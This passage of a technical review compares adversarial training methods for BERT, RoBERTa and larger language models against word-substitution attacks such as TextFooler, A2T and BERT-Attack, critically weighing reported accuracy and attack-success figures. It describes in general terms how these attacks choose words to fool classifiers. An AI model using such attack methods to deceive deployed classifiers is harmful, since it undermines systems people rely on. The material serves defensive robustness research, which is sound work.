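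A larger radius causes a different problem, because it includes every nearby word, whatever its meaning. A radius that includes most synonyms of "good" could also include "bad", which is close to "good" in the sentiment model of Miyato and colleagues, and training would then push the model to give both words the same label. Attack programs avoid this by measuring closeness in a different embedding space. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method* (2020), for example, counts two words as synonyms if they lie within 0.5 of each other in GloVe, an older set of word vectors, after an adjustment called counter-fitting that separates antonyms. Two words that are close in the adjusted vectors need not be close in BERT's own embeddings.

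*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* makes the related objection that a ball of fixed radius often does not match the region where a word's substitutes lie. In *SemRoDe*, Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) ran about 30 steps of FreeLB++, the variant of FreeLB without a radius, on a news item to show where a long search can end up. When they replaced each shifted embedding with the nearest word, "Tiger Woods already lost out on the majors" became "Tiger Woods strong lost partners love the majors".

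Some edits match no embedding shift of any size, because shifting existing embeddings cannot add tokens. A rare synonym or a misspelling can split into more tokens than the original word, which moves every later token to a new position. This may be one reason why the shifts that Cohen and colleagues used did not cover character edits.

### Eight versions of BERT under four attacks

The most direct comparison of the two kinds of training is by Altinisik and colleagues, who fine-tuned BERT in eight ways on film reviews. One version had ordinary training and the other seven fall into three groups:

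- **Data augmentation** adds reworded examples that do not target the model's weaknesses. SSMBA hides some words and lets a language model fill them in, while back-translation translates a text into another language and back.
- **Word substitution** trains on texts that an attack program has altered to mislead the model. The three versions use the attacks A2T, A2T-MLM and BERT-Attack.
- **Embedding-space training** uses either PGD with the true label or smoothness regularisation, both with three ascent steps.

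They trained every version separately on IMDB and on MR, and used Yelp reviews to measure out-of-distribution accuracy. They then attacked each model with TextFooler, A2T, BAE (which takes replacement words from BERT's predictions) and PSO (which swaps words that share units of meaning). The table shows accuracy and the attack success rate averaged over the four attacks, both in per cent.

| Training | IMDB accuracy | Yelp, after IMDB | Attack success, IMDB | MR accuracy | Yelp, after MR | Attack success, MR |
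|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.49 | 91.24 | 63.8 | 85.27 | 87.06 | 62.0 |
| SSMBA | 93.49 | 91.17 | 61.0 | 85.24 | 87.72 | 60.3 |
| Back-translation | 93.44 | 91.50 | 41.6 | 84.96 | 87.77 | 56.5 |
| A2T | 92.59 | 89.97 | 59.5 | 83.58 | 83.62 | 56.1 |
| A2T-MLM | 92.70 | 89.15 | 49.2 | 83.90 | 81.79 | 57.2 |
| BERT-Attack | 92.63 | 90.04 | 52.6 | 84.61 | 80.41 | 56.1 |
| Smoothness | 93.24 | 92.09 | 71.4 | 86.49 | 81.80 | 61.5 |
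| PGD | 93.80 | 92.11 | 66.2 | 86.59 | 88.16 | 60.5 |

PGD training scores highest in all four accuracy columns, but some of the gains are small. The 0.3-point gain on IMDB is about twice the sampling error of a single accuracy figure on 25,000 reviews. The 1.3-point gain on MR is not much larger than the sampling error, if the test set has about 1,000 sentences.

The training did not make the models resistant to changed words. Average attack success rose from 63.8% to 66.2% on IMDB and fell from 62.0% to 60.5% on MR. These averages hide large changes in opposite directions:

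| Attack | IMDB, ordinary | IMDB, PGD | IMDB, smoothness | MR, ordinary | MR, PGD | MR, smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80.6 | 94.7 | 91.5 | 82.1 | 87.8 | 88.6 |
| A2T | 59.5 | 43.0 | 56.9 | 33.8 | 20.9 | 22.3 |
| BAE | 68.8 | 61.0 | 66.5 | 52.1 | 52.9 | 55.3 |
| PSO | 46.4 | 66.2 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 80.7 | 79.8 |

In all four comparisons, embedding-space training made A2T less successful and TextFooler more successful. The difference may come from how the attacks choose which words to change. A2T picks the word whose embedding has the largest loss gradient, and embedding-space training flattens those gradients. TextFooler deletes words one at a time and measures the change in the model's confidence. The training may therefore have led A2T to choose the wrong words without making the model less vulnerable to word changes. This can't explain every result, because BAE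 also chooses words without using gradients, yet it became less successful on IMDB.

All three kinds of word-substitution training lowered the average attack success rate on both datasets, by 4 to 15 points. They also lowered accuracy, by 0.8 to 0.9 points on IMDB and by 0.7 to 1.7 on MR. Accuracy fell most, by 3.4 to 6.7 points, when models trained on MR were tested on Yelp. Altinisik and colleagues suggest that accuracy falls because some substitutions change the meaning of a review but training keeps the old label, so the model learns from mislabelled examples.

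They conclude that word-substitution training gives better robustness than data augmentation, but their averages do not support this for back-translation. On IMDB, back-translation had by far the lowest attack success rate and barely reduced accuracy. On MR, it was within half a point of the best method. It also took 210 minutes on IMDB, compared with about 1,500 for the fastest word-substitution training.

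Smoothness regularisation gave the least consistent results. After training on MR, it raised accuracy on MR by 1.2 points but lowered accuracy on Yelp from 87.06% to 81.80%, a loss that measuring clean accuracy on MR alone would have missed. After training on IMDB, it slightly lowered accuracy on IMDB and raised it on Yelp. The method also had the highest average attack success rate on IMDB. Altinisik and colleagues attribute its poor robustness to noisy labels, since many reviews are neither clearly positive nor clearly negative. But the smoothness penalty does not use the labels, so noisy labels should harm PGD training on the true label at least as much. Altinisik and colleagues do not explain the fall on Yelp or report the variation between runs, so it is unclear whether the fall is typical.

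### Neurons and parts of speech

To find out why accuracy improved, Altinisik and colleagues looked at individual neurons. They fine-tuned new models to label each word's part of speech, once with ordinary training and once with each embedding-space method. For each part of speech, they found the five neurons most associated with it, listed the words that activated those neurons most strongly, and counted how many of those words were that part of speech.

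Across the eight categories that Altinisik and colleagues list, 33 of 71 words matched under ordinary training (46%), 40 of 76 under smoothness regularisation (53%) and 48 of 73 under PGD (66%). They infer that the training makes neurons more specialised and that this explains the better accuracy. The results vary by category. PGD raised the share of matches for adjectives from 2 of 15 to 6 of 10, but both methods lowered it for past-tense verbs from 5 of 5 to none.

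A second test used only the ten highest-ranked neurons to predict part of speech. The scores were 34.2% for ordinary training, 35.3% for PGD and 38.6% for smoothness regularisation. If specialised neurons explained the gains in the sentiment experiments, smoothness regularisation should have done best there too, but PGD did best and smoothness regularisation lost 5 points on Yelp after training on MR. PGD's lead over ordinary training in the ten-neuron test is only 1.1 points, and the neurons come from models trained on a different task, so the analysis is weak evidence about why sentiment accuracy rose.

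### Training on substituted words without losing accuracy

Word-substitution training does not have to reduce accuracy. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (Yoo and Qi, 2021) introduced A2T so that such training would need less computation. A2T ranks all the words in a text by importance with one gradient computation, whereas TextFooler runs the model separately for each word. A2T then uses a small language model to check that the altered text is similar to the original. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds with A2T and 17,268 with TextFooler.

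They trained BERT for one ordinary epoch and three adversarial ones. In each adversarial epoch, they altered a number of texts equal to 20% of the training set. A2T takes replacement words from counter-fitted word vectors, while the variant A2T-MLM takes them from BERT's own predictions. The table gives means over three runs. SNLI is a set of sentence pairs in which the model judges whether one sentence entails the other.

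| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, A2T | Accuracy, A2T-MLM | TextFooler success, ordinary | TextFooler success, A2T | TextFooler success, A2T-MLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 93.97 | 94.49 | 93.05 | 85.0 | 66.0 | 88.2 |
| MR | 85.40 | 85.61 | 83.80 | 91.6 | 90.6 | 89.0 |
| Yelp | 96.34 | 96.68 | 95.85 | 55.9 | 57.9 | 67.7 |
| SNLI | 90.29 | 90.16 | 87.87 | 97.5 | 92.2 | 94.1 |

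A2T training raised clean accuracy on three of the four datasets, while A2T-MLM lowered it on all four. Yoo and Qi attribute the difference to the quality of the substitutes. A2T-MLM uses BERT, which proposes words that fit the sentence but can reverse its meaning, such as "bad" for "good" before "film". If the old label is kept after such a swap, the model trains on a mislabelled example. A2T uses counter-fitted vectors, which are more likely to supply real synonyms. However, A2T training on MR lowered accuracy on Yelp from 90.6% to 88.5%.

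Altinisik and colleagues used the settings from this paper but found that A2T training lowered accuracy on IMDB by 0.9 points and made TextFooler more successful. Neither result has an obvious explanation. In both studies, models trained with A2T-MLM also resisted several attacks, which suggests that the source of the substitutes matters less for robustness than one might expect.

The benefit also depends on how closely the test attack matches the one used in training. On IMDB, A2T training cut the A2T attack's success rate by 70%, from 42.9% to 12.7%, but cut TextFooler's by only 22%. On MR, TextFooler's success rate barely changed.

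### FreeLB++ and a wider search

*Searching for an Effective Defender* reports much better protection from embedding-space training. The benchmark compares 12 ways of training or defending BERT under the same attacks, including FreeLB++ with 30 ascent steps for AG News (news items sorted by topic) and 10 for IMDB. The table shows the percentage of texts that the model still classified correctly under attack.

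| Defence | AG News, clean | AG News, TextFooler | AG News, BERT-Attack | IMDB, clean | IMDB, TextFooler | IMDB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 19.1 | 27.2 | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.8 |
| Attacked examples added to training data | 94.4 | 38.6 | 42.9 | 91.9 | 19.0 | 7.4 |
| PGD | 94.7 | 24.8 | 39.4 | 93.2 | 26.0 | 21.0 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 43.9 | 93.0 | 29.4 | 21.7 |
| Convex hull of synonyms | 92.3 | 28.2 | 32.7 | 87.8 | 19.4 | 11.0 |
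| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 39.3 | 91.5 | 39.5 | 38.5 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 49.5 | 92.3 | 22.0 | 36.0 |
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 41.8 | 93.2 | 45.3 | 39.9 |

SAFER and RanMASK combine a model's predictions over many randomly altered copies of each text. FreeLB++ beat both of them and every other defence tested in three of the four attack columns above, while matching or exceeding their clean accuracy. On IMDB, it cut TextFooler's success rate from 88.8% to 51.0%. The exception was BERT-Attack on AG News, where ordinary FreeLB did slightly better than FreeLB++ and RanMASK did much better.

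The convex-hull method did worse than FreeLB++, even though it restricts shifts to mixtures of a word's synonyms, which should suit word substitutions better than a ball does. This was partly because the defender and the attacker had different synonym lists. When they shared a list, the method's accuracy under TextFooler on AG News rose from 28.2% to 39.0%. FreeLB++ needs no list, so a mismatch cannot affect it.

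Clean accuracy peaked at five steps for both PGD and FreeLB++, but accuracy under attack peaked later, at about ten steps for PGD and 30 for FreeLB++, and then fell. *Searching for an Effective Defender* attributes the fall to shifted examples that no longer resemble the originals. Formento and colleagues likewise found that training got worse when many steps turned embeddings into other words.

### Why the results conflict

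PGD training raised clean accuracy on IMDB in both *Searching for an Effective Defender* and the study by Altinisik and colleagues. But TextFooler's success rate fell from 88.8% to 72.3% in the first study and rose from 80.6% to 94.7% in the second. The studies differ in the size of the search, the limits on the attacks and possibly the size of the model.

The evidence is strongest for the size of the search, because the benchmark varied only the search radius on AG News. The undefended model scored 19.1% under TextFooler and 27.2% under BERT-Attack.

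| Radius | PGD, clean | PGD, TextFooler | PGD, BERT-Attack | FreeLB, clean | FreeLB, TextFooler | FreeLB, BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 94.9 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 95.4 | 30.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.1 | 95.3 | 43.6 | 45.1 | 95.5 | 36.1 | 40.0 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 45.2 | 45.3 | 94.9 | 45.8 | 42.5 |

With a radius of 0.01, PGD training hardly helped against TextFooler. Raising the radius to 1 accounts for about 90% of PGD's gain over the undefended model and about 57% of FreeLB's. A radius of 1 gave the same results as no limit, so no shift was longer than 1, but the longest must have exceeded 0.1. The longest shifts were therefore roughly 30 to 300 times as long as those of Altinisik and colleagues, who used a radius of 0.003. That small radius could well explain why their PGD training gave no general protection.

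The distance between words only partly explains how well this training protects against changed words. At a radius of 0.01, which is below the smallest distance measured between words in BERT-tiny, FreeLB raised accuracy under TextFooler by 11 points and under BERT-Attack by 16. A larger radius brought no further gain against BERT-Attack. Training within a small radius evidently also changes the model's behaviour beyond it, sometimes for the better. It cannot guarantee protection against changed words, because they lie outside the radius, so the amount of protection has to be measured experimentally.

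Limits on the attacks probably account for some of the difference. *Searching for an Effective Defender* lets an attacker change at most 30% of the words in a news item and 10% in a film review. It also allows no more than 50 synonyms per word, requires the altered text to be similar to the original, and caps the attacker's queries to the model at 50 times the length of the text. Altinisik and colleagues list no such limits.

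These limits did not make the undefended model look robust, since TextFooler succeeded against it more often than in the other study, but they may matter more for a trained model. TextFooler typically needs to change about 6% of the words in an IMDB review to fool ordinary BERT. A model that fails only after 12% of the words have changed would count as robust under a 10% cap but not without one. On IMDB, TextFooler made about twice as many queries on average against FreeLB++ as against the undefended model (1,026 and 488). The query cap is about 10,400 for a typical review, so the cap on changed words is more likely to have stopped the attacks.

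The choice of attack can matter even more for other defences. Attacks such as TextFooler use small changes in a model's confidence to choose which word to change next. On AG News, SAFER keeps 31.8% accuracy under TextFooler when it averages the model's scores over altered copies of the text, and 78.6% when it counts votes instead, mainly because votes give the attacker less information. *Searching for an Effective Defender* warns against comparing the two kinds of result.

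A separate test suggests that the success of FreeLB++ depends partly on the dataset. Formento and colleagues used it on MR, a dataset of single sentences, and attacked the models with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, PWWS (which takes synonyms from a thesaurus) and TextBugger (which mixes spelling changes and word swaps). On average, FreeLB++ lowered the attack success rate only from 78.7% to 76.5% for BERT and from 79.3% to 75.5% for RoBERTa. It lowered BERT's clean accuracy from 86.0% to 84.2% but raised RoBERTa's from 89.6% to 91.6%.

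Robustness on MR seems hard to improve with most methods. Adding TextFooler's altered sentences to BERT's training data slightly raised TextFooler's success rate, from 84.0% to 86.2%, although a similar method had doubled accuracy under attack on AG News. A2T training did not help against TextFooler either, much as Yoo and Qi had found on the same dataset. In a short sentence, one or two words often express the whole judgement, so swapping a single word can do more damage than in a long review.

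Formento and colleagues' method, SemRoDe, did much better. It also trains on substituted words, but adds a penalty on the distance between the model's internal representations of original texts and of altered ones, taken as two groups. The two groups lie far apart in an ordinary model, and the penalty brings them together. With altered sentences from TextFooler, SemRoDe cut BERT's average attack success rate on MR to 56.3% at a clean accuracy of 85.8%. Formento and colleagues expect their models to remain vulnerable to shifted embeddings that match no word, because training never includes any. If they are right, text robustness does not imply embedding robustness either.

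Model size has the least evidence behind it. Altinisik and colleagues state that they used BERT-small, but they label some results as BERT-base. Their ordinary model scored 93.5% on IMDB, above the 92.1% in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, so it was not a weaker classifier. None of these studies varies model size while keeping the radius, attacks and data fixed.

The larger radius and extra steps together explain most of the protection on AG News, and the cap on changed words may have increased it on IMDB. None of these factors explains why TextFooler succeeded more often after PGD training in the experiments of Altinisik and colleagues. A very small radius should have left the success rate roughly unchanged.

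Part of the answer may be that attacks can count as successful even when they change a text's meaning. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, used human ratings of individual swaps and a probabilistic analysis to examine four word-substitution attacks. They concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed did not preserve meaning. Jin and colleagues' finding that people gave 92% of original and altered sentences the same label is much more favourable, but the two results are compatible, because swapping "film" for "photograph" changes the meaning of a review without changing whether it is positive.

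When a swap does reverse the correct label, a model that correctly predicts the new label is counted as fooled. A more accurate model could then have a higher attack success rate. Yoo and Qi suggest this is why A2T-MLM succeeded more often against RoBERTa than against BERT on IMDB (81.5% vs. 76.6%), although RoBERTa is the better classifier. The same effect could have raised TextFooler's success rate against PGD-trained models, but the rise of 14 points on IMDB is large for an accuracy gain of 0.3 points. Having people label the successful attacks on models trained with and without PGD would show how much of the rise comes from reversed labels.

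### Larger models in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and RoBERTa. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* uses FreeLB as a baseline for LLaMA-3 8B. Training used LoRA and three ascent steps, with a radius of 0.15 to 0.6 depending on the dataset. The attacks were TextFooler, TextBugger, PWWS and a program that makes typing errors. FEVER tests fact-checking, HotpotQA tests answering questions that need several steps, and SIQA tests reasoning about social situations. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

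| Dataset | No defence, clean | FreeLB, clean | No defence, attacked | FreeLB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 51.8 | 76.3 | 24.5 | 67.3 |
| HotpotQA | 44.0 | 46.8 | 51.0 | 43.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.1 | 74.1 | 48.0 | 22.1 |
| SIQA | 52.6 | 82.1 | 40.6 | 65.0 |

FreeLB raised clean accuracy on all four datasets, but it raised accuracy under attack on only two and lowered it on the other two. On CommonsenseQA, the attacked FreeLB model did little better than the 20% expected from guessing. The paper attributes the harm to the mismatch between continuous shifts in training and discrete word changes in testing. That explanation fits the geometry of the embedding space, but it does not explain why the same mismatch did so little harm on FEVER and SIQA.

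The comparison also looks unreliable. Clean accuracy rose by 25 to 30 points, far more than the usual one point, which suggests that the undefended model was fine-tuned less effectively. If so, much of FreeLB's advantage under attack on FEVER and SIQA could come simply from learning the task better. On HotpotQA, the undefended model even scored higher under attack than on clean questions. The CommonsenseQA results are harder to dismiss, because FreeLB had the higher clean accuracy there but less than half the undefended model's accuracy under attack.

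On two technical datasets not used in training, FreeLB again helped more consistently with clean text. It raised clean accuracy from 49.0% to 62.5% on questions about aerospace engineering and from 45.0% to 48.0% on climate science. Under attack, accuracy on the aerospace questions was about 45% with or without FreeLB, while accuracy on climate science rose from 27.0% to 34.2%. The aerospace set has only 80 questions, so its scores are imprecise.

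An attacker who searches for the worst wording tests a model more harshly than a user who happens to phrase a request differently. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, use shifted embeddings to prepare models for ordinary differences in phrasing. They use reinforcement learning to train models to answer questions about images, with a program that checks each answer and rewards correct ones. Models trained this way can come to depend on the exact wording of the instruction, such as how it asks them to format the answer.

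Their method, PIRL, shifts the embeddings of the instruction but not those of the image or the question. It searches within an L2 radius for a shift that lowers the expected reward. A smoothness penalty then penalises changes in the model's output when the instruction embeddings shift. PIRL also trains with five different instruction templates, and its reward distinguishes a wrong answer from a correctly reasoned one in the wrong format, whereas ordinary rewards score both the same.

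Tang and colleagues then tested the models with up to 15 rewordings of the instruction. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy over seven benchmarks fell by an average of 2.9 points with standard reinforcement learning, 1.1 points when that training also used the five templates, and 0.1 points with PIRL. For the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, it fell by 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5 points.

These averages do not show that the embedding shifts caused the improvement. A further experiment on exam questions removed parts of the method:

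| Five templates | Embedding shifts | New reward | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, reworded | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 44.2 | 41.9 | −2.3 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 44.3 | 43.4 | −0.9 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 44.4 | 44.4 | 0.0 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 44.5 | 45.1 | +0.6 |

Adding the shifts to the other two parts improved the change by 0.6 points, within the 1.5 points that Tang and colleagues treat as inconclusive. No run used the shifts alone. With the new reward in place, the five reworded templates without shifts did better than the shifts without templates, though this difference is also inconclusive. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that a shifted instruction need not correspond to any real prompt, which also matters for chat models trained on shifted embeddings to refuse harmful requests.

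## Overfitting caused by examples the model already gets wrong

Embedding-space adversarial training sometimes lowers clean accuracy, and one proposed cause is how it treats training examples that the model misclassifies. Altinisik, Messaoud and colleagues (2022), in *A3T*, argue that the usual search for perturbations makes these examples even harder, and that a flexible model overfits when it tries to fit them. Their remedy, accuracy-aware adversarial training (A3T), changes only the label used in the search.

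### A shift away from the boundary

Suppose a linear classifier has the boundary x₁ + x₂ = 1, with both weights equal to 1, and a perturbation can move each coordinate by at most 0.1. The point (0.7, 0.7) has the true label +1 and is classified correctly. The perturbation that raises its loss most moves it to (0.6, 0.6), closer to the boundary. Training on that point widens the margin, as intended.

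The point (0.4, 0.4) also has the true label +1, but its score is 0.4 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, so the classifier labels it −1. The worst-case shift again lowers both coordinates, moving the point to (0.3, 0.3), further from the boundary and deeper among the examples labelled −1. A linear model can only move or tilt its boundary in response, but a flexible one can bend the boundary around the point. The flexible model then misclassifies new −1 examples that fall inside the bend.

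A3T uses the label the model predicts to compute the shift, then trains on the true label. For a correctly classified example the two labels are the same, so nothing changes. For (0.4, 0.4), the shift now makes the predicted label −1 less likely, moving the point to (0.5, 0.5), exactly on the boundary. The last column of the table gives the slope of the loss with respect to the score, which measures how strongly the example influences the model's training update.

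| Training point for (0.4, 0.4) | Position | Loss | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.798 | 0.550 |
| Usual worst-case shift | (0.3, 0.3) | 0.913 | 0.599 |
| A3T | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.500 |

For misclassified examples, the A3T point has a lower loss than the original, so it is not an adversarial example. Training on these points is closer to training on slightly easier copies of the originals.

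The paper proves more generally that, for a linear model with logistic loss, the A3T version of a misclassified example lies closer to the decision boundary than the usual version. If the example's score is wrong by s and the largest allowed shift changes the score by c, the usual search leaves it wrong by s + c, while A3T leaves it a distance of |s − c| from zero. In the case above, s and c are both 0.2, so the A3T point lands on the boundary. With a larger c, it would cross to the correct side.

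The theorem shows only where the shifted points lie, not that the usual points cause overfitting. It also applies only to linear models, whose boundaries cannot bend, so it does not cover the harmful step in the argument. With three or more labels, as in MNLI, moving an example away from the wrong label may move it towards another wrong label instead of the right one.

*A3T* tests the argument that perturbing misclassified examples causes overfitting, using artificial data with two classes shaped like interlocking crescents and projected into 100 dimensions. A small network trained on 16 points per class, first without perturbations and then with them. Ordinary adversarial training pushed copies of misclassified points in among the other class, while A3T placed them between the original points and the boundary. Across 50 runs with different training points, A3T reached 83.6% accuracy, 1.2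 percentage points more than ordinary adversarial training. This supports the argument, although the gain is small for a task designed to make overfitting easy.

### Where DeBERTa loses accuracy

The language experiments in *A3T* use DeBERTa-base and seven GLUE tasks, leaving out STS-B and WNLI. The researchers fine-tuned each model normally for three epochs, then froze its first five layers and trained it for three more, either on unchanged embeddings or on embeddings shifted by three PGD steps with a radius of 0.01. The attack at test time also shifted embeddings, so the results measure robustness to embedding shifts, not to changed words.

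| Training in the last three epochs | Average score, no attack | Average score, embedding attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.7 | 5.1 |
| Adversarial | 77.6 | 38.8 |
| A3T | 81.2 | 40.3 |

On these averages, A3T recovers more than half of the lost clean performance and is slightly more robust. But almost all of the loss comes from two tasks. Adversarial training lowered the MRPC score from 88.7 to 69.8 and the CoLA score from 61.7 to 37.0, a combined fall of 43.6 points. The average over seven tasks fell by 6.1 points, or about 43 in total, so the combined score on the other five tasks barely changed.

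A3T recovers the lost performance on MRPC but not on CoLA. Full recovery on MRPC alone would raise the average by 2.7 points, three-quarters of A3T's 3.6-point advantage over ordinary adversarial training. The headline result therefore depends heavily on one dataset with 3,700 training examples.

The MRPC score of 69.8% is also suspiciously close to what a model would get by ignoring the text. In 279 of the 408 pairs in MRPC's development set, the two sentences have the same meaning, so a model that always answers "same" scores 68.4%. (Researchers usually report GLUE results on the development sets because the test labels are not public.) A model that scores 69.8% gets only about six more pairs right.

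That looks more like a collapse in training than overfitting. An overfitted model has learned from its training examples, including accidental details, whereas a model that gives nearly every input the same answer has learned very little or has lost what it knew. The perturbation radius may be the cause. *A3T* describes the bound as typically a limit on each coordinate, and if that holds for the GLUE runs, 0.01 is a thousand times SMART's radius. Cohen and colleagues found that BERT-base's accuracy on Banking77 fell to 4.4% when they moved every coordinate by 0.01. The CoLA model did not collapse completely, since its score is a correlation and would be zero if it always gave the same answer.

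RTE also fits the overfitting account poorly. It has fewer training examples than MRPC and is harder for models, so they should misclassify many of its examples and overfit to them. Yet there is almost no net loss across the five tasks that include RTE. A3T may have helped on MRPC simply because its gentler shifts kept training stable. Ordinary adversarial training with a smaller radius would test this. If it also restored performance on MRPC, the direction of the shift for misclassified examples would matter less than its size.

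This objection applies less to the image results. On CIFAR-10, A3T improved both clean and robust accuracy by about two points over ordinary adversarial training, and neither showed signs of collapse. A3T did not stop robust overfitting, which suggests that misclassified examples are not the main cause.

### A separate radius for each example

Another remedy is to shift difficult examples less. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, argue against using the same radius for every example. In their example, the allowed region around a CIFAR-10 photograph of a bird contains images that look like deer. A model that predicts "bird" throughout this region must misclassify those images. Other photographs could be shifted much further without becoming ambiguous.

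Their method, IAAT, stores a radius for each training example and adjusts it after every epoch. The radius grows if PGD fails to change the model's answer at a slightly larger radius, and shrinks if PGD succeeds at the current one. The first few epochs use the same radius for all examples, because an untrained network gets most of them wrong and the radii would otherwise shrink at once. IAAT does not shift examples that the model misclassifies. In the worked case above, it would train on (0.4, 0.4) itself, with a loss of 0.798, between the losses for A3T and the usual search.

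The clean accuracy of image classifiers rose considerably. The robust accuracies below were measured against PGD attacks with 1,000 steps and a radius of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale, except in the last row, where the radius is 16.

| Dataset and network | Clean, fixed radius | Clean, IAAT | Robust, fixed radius | Robust, IAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 87.3% | 42.4% | 41.2% |
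| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.1% | 63.9% | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, radius 8 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 49.1% | 54.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, radius 16 | 51.0% | 62.7% | 35.8% | 22.7% |

Robustness on CIFAR-100 falls by 2.8 points, which is about a seventh of the robust accuracy there, although Balaji and colleagues call the fall marginal. On ImageNet, IAAT is better against the smaller attack and much worse against the larger one. Part of the benefit is therefore what one would expect from training with a smaller average radius, but not all of it, because on CIFAR-10 IAAT also beat a range of models trained with smaller fixed radii.

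Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) is similar. It measures how far each correctly classified example is from the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away until that distance reaches a chosen maximum (*Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, 2023). For misclassified examples it uses the plain loss. *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) reports that MMA was no more robust than standard adversarial training against AutoAttack, a set of strong attacks used to test defences. The method in that paper sets perturbation radii by a formula instead of a search and gives much larger radii to examples that are already robust.

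None of these experiments involves text. Applying the idea to embeddings would need some care, because FreeLB's radius already affects long and short texts differently, and setting a radius for each example would mix that difference with the example's difficulty.

### Misclassified examples as a source of robustness

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) report in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* that leaving misclassified examples unperturbed can make a model less robust. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 with PGD until it classified 87% of the training images correctly. They then took the remaining 13% and an equally large set of correctly classified images, and retrained the network, treating one of the two sets differently.

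Robust accuracy dropped sharply without perturbations to the misclassified images, but removing them from the correctly classified images made little difference. Replacing the ten-step search with a single step barely mattered for misclassified images but reduced robustness when applied to correctly classified ones. Training evidently requires some perturbation of the misclassified images, though not an especially precise one.

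This seems to conflict with A3T, which reverses the shift on only these examples and still gains robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, Wang and colleagues removed the shift or weakened the search, but never turned the shift towards the boundary. They also fixed the set of misclassified images in advance, while A3T identifies them again at every training step. They measured robust accuracy, and a fall in it does not rule out the rise in clean accuracy that IAAT found.

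Their own method, misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART), keeps the usual shifts and adds a smoothness penalty that is stronger for examples the model gets wrong:

loss on the shifted example + λ × (KL divergence between the two outputs) × (1 − p),

where p is the probability the model gives to the true label before the shift. For (0.4, 0.4), p is 0.450, so the penalty has a weight of 0.550. An example that the model classifies correctly with 99% confidence has a weight of 0.01. The first term is also a strengthened version of the usual loss, which additionally penalises the most likely wrong label.

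With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, MART raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 47.6% to 55.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 84.4% to 83.1%. It is thus a remedy for weak robustness more than for lost clean accuracy. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2023), in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, later compared several methods on the same type of network:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | PGD attack | AutoAttack |
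|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 83.8% | 51.4% | 47.7% |
| TRADES | 82.5% | 52.2% | 48.9% |
| MART | 82.2% | 53.9% | 48.0% |
| UIAT | 85.0% | 54.6% | 49.1% |

MART's lead over standard adversarial training shrinks from 2.5 points under PGD to 0.4 under AutoAttack, so much of its apparent robustness depends on the attack used. In *A3T*'s tests, with MART's strengthened loss replaced by the ordinary one, A3T's clean accuracy was 4.7 points higher than MART's, and A3T was more robust in three of four comparisons.

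### How smoothness can protect a wrong answer

TRADES and MART include a smoothness penalty, as SMART and ALUM do for text. Because the penalty does not use the true label, it pushes the model to give the same wrong answer throughout the region around a misclassified example.

At the point (0.4, 0.4), for example, the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.450. Moving to (0.3, 0.3) lowers this to 0.401, and moving to (0.5, 0.5) raises it to 0.500. The KL divergence from the original output is about 0.005 in both cases, so the penalty is about the same whether the answer improves or worsens by a given amount.

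Only the loss on the true label pushes the model to correct a wrong prediction. The larger the smoothness penalty's weight, the harder that correction becomes, because changing the prediction at one point means changing it across the whole neighbourhood. This may be part of why Miyato and colleagues' smoothness penalty raised the error on Rotten Tomatoes, where no true-label loss corrected the model's mistakes on unlabelled sentences.

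The same property helps when the label is wrong, so whether smoothness improves accuracy depends on whether the model or the label is wrong more often. Early in training or on a hard task, the model is more likely to be wrong than the label.

MART applies the penalty most strongly where it can do this kind of harm, though its first term counters the effect by training the shifted copy on the true label. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020) goes further and deliberately treats the model's wrong output as the label when it stabilises misclassified examples. A stable wrong answer is of little use to someone who wants correct ones, but the paper aims at certified robustness, a proof that no shift within the radius changes the answer, and it reports that the approach also limits the fall in accuracy.

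UIAT, the last method in the table, keeps the penalty but matches the shifted example to a copy shifted in the direction that lowers the loss, rather than to the original. Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call such copies inverse adversarial examples. To save time, they compute one helpful shift for each class and apply it to all the class's images. UIAT had the highest accuracy of the four methods, both on clean images and under each of the two attacks. Like A3T, it shifts examples towards the correct answer, but it does so for every example and alongside the usual harmful shift.

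Adding an ordinary smoothness penalty to A3T, by contrast, brought no benefit. *A3T* attributes this to a conflict near misclassified examples, where A3T adds copies with the true label but the penalty pushes the model towards the wrong one.

### Labels that no longer fit

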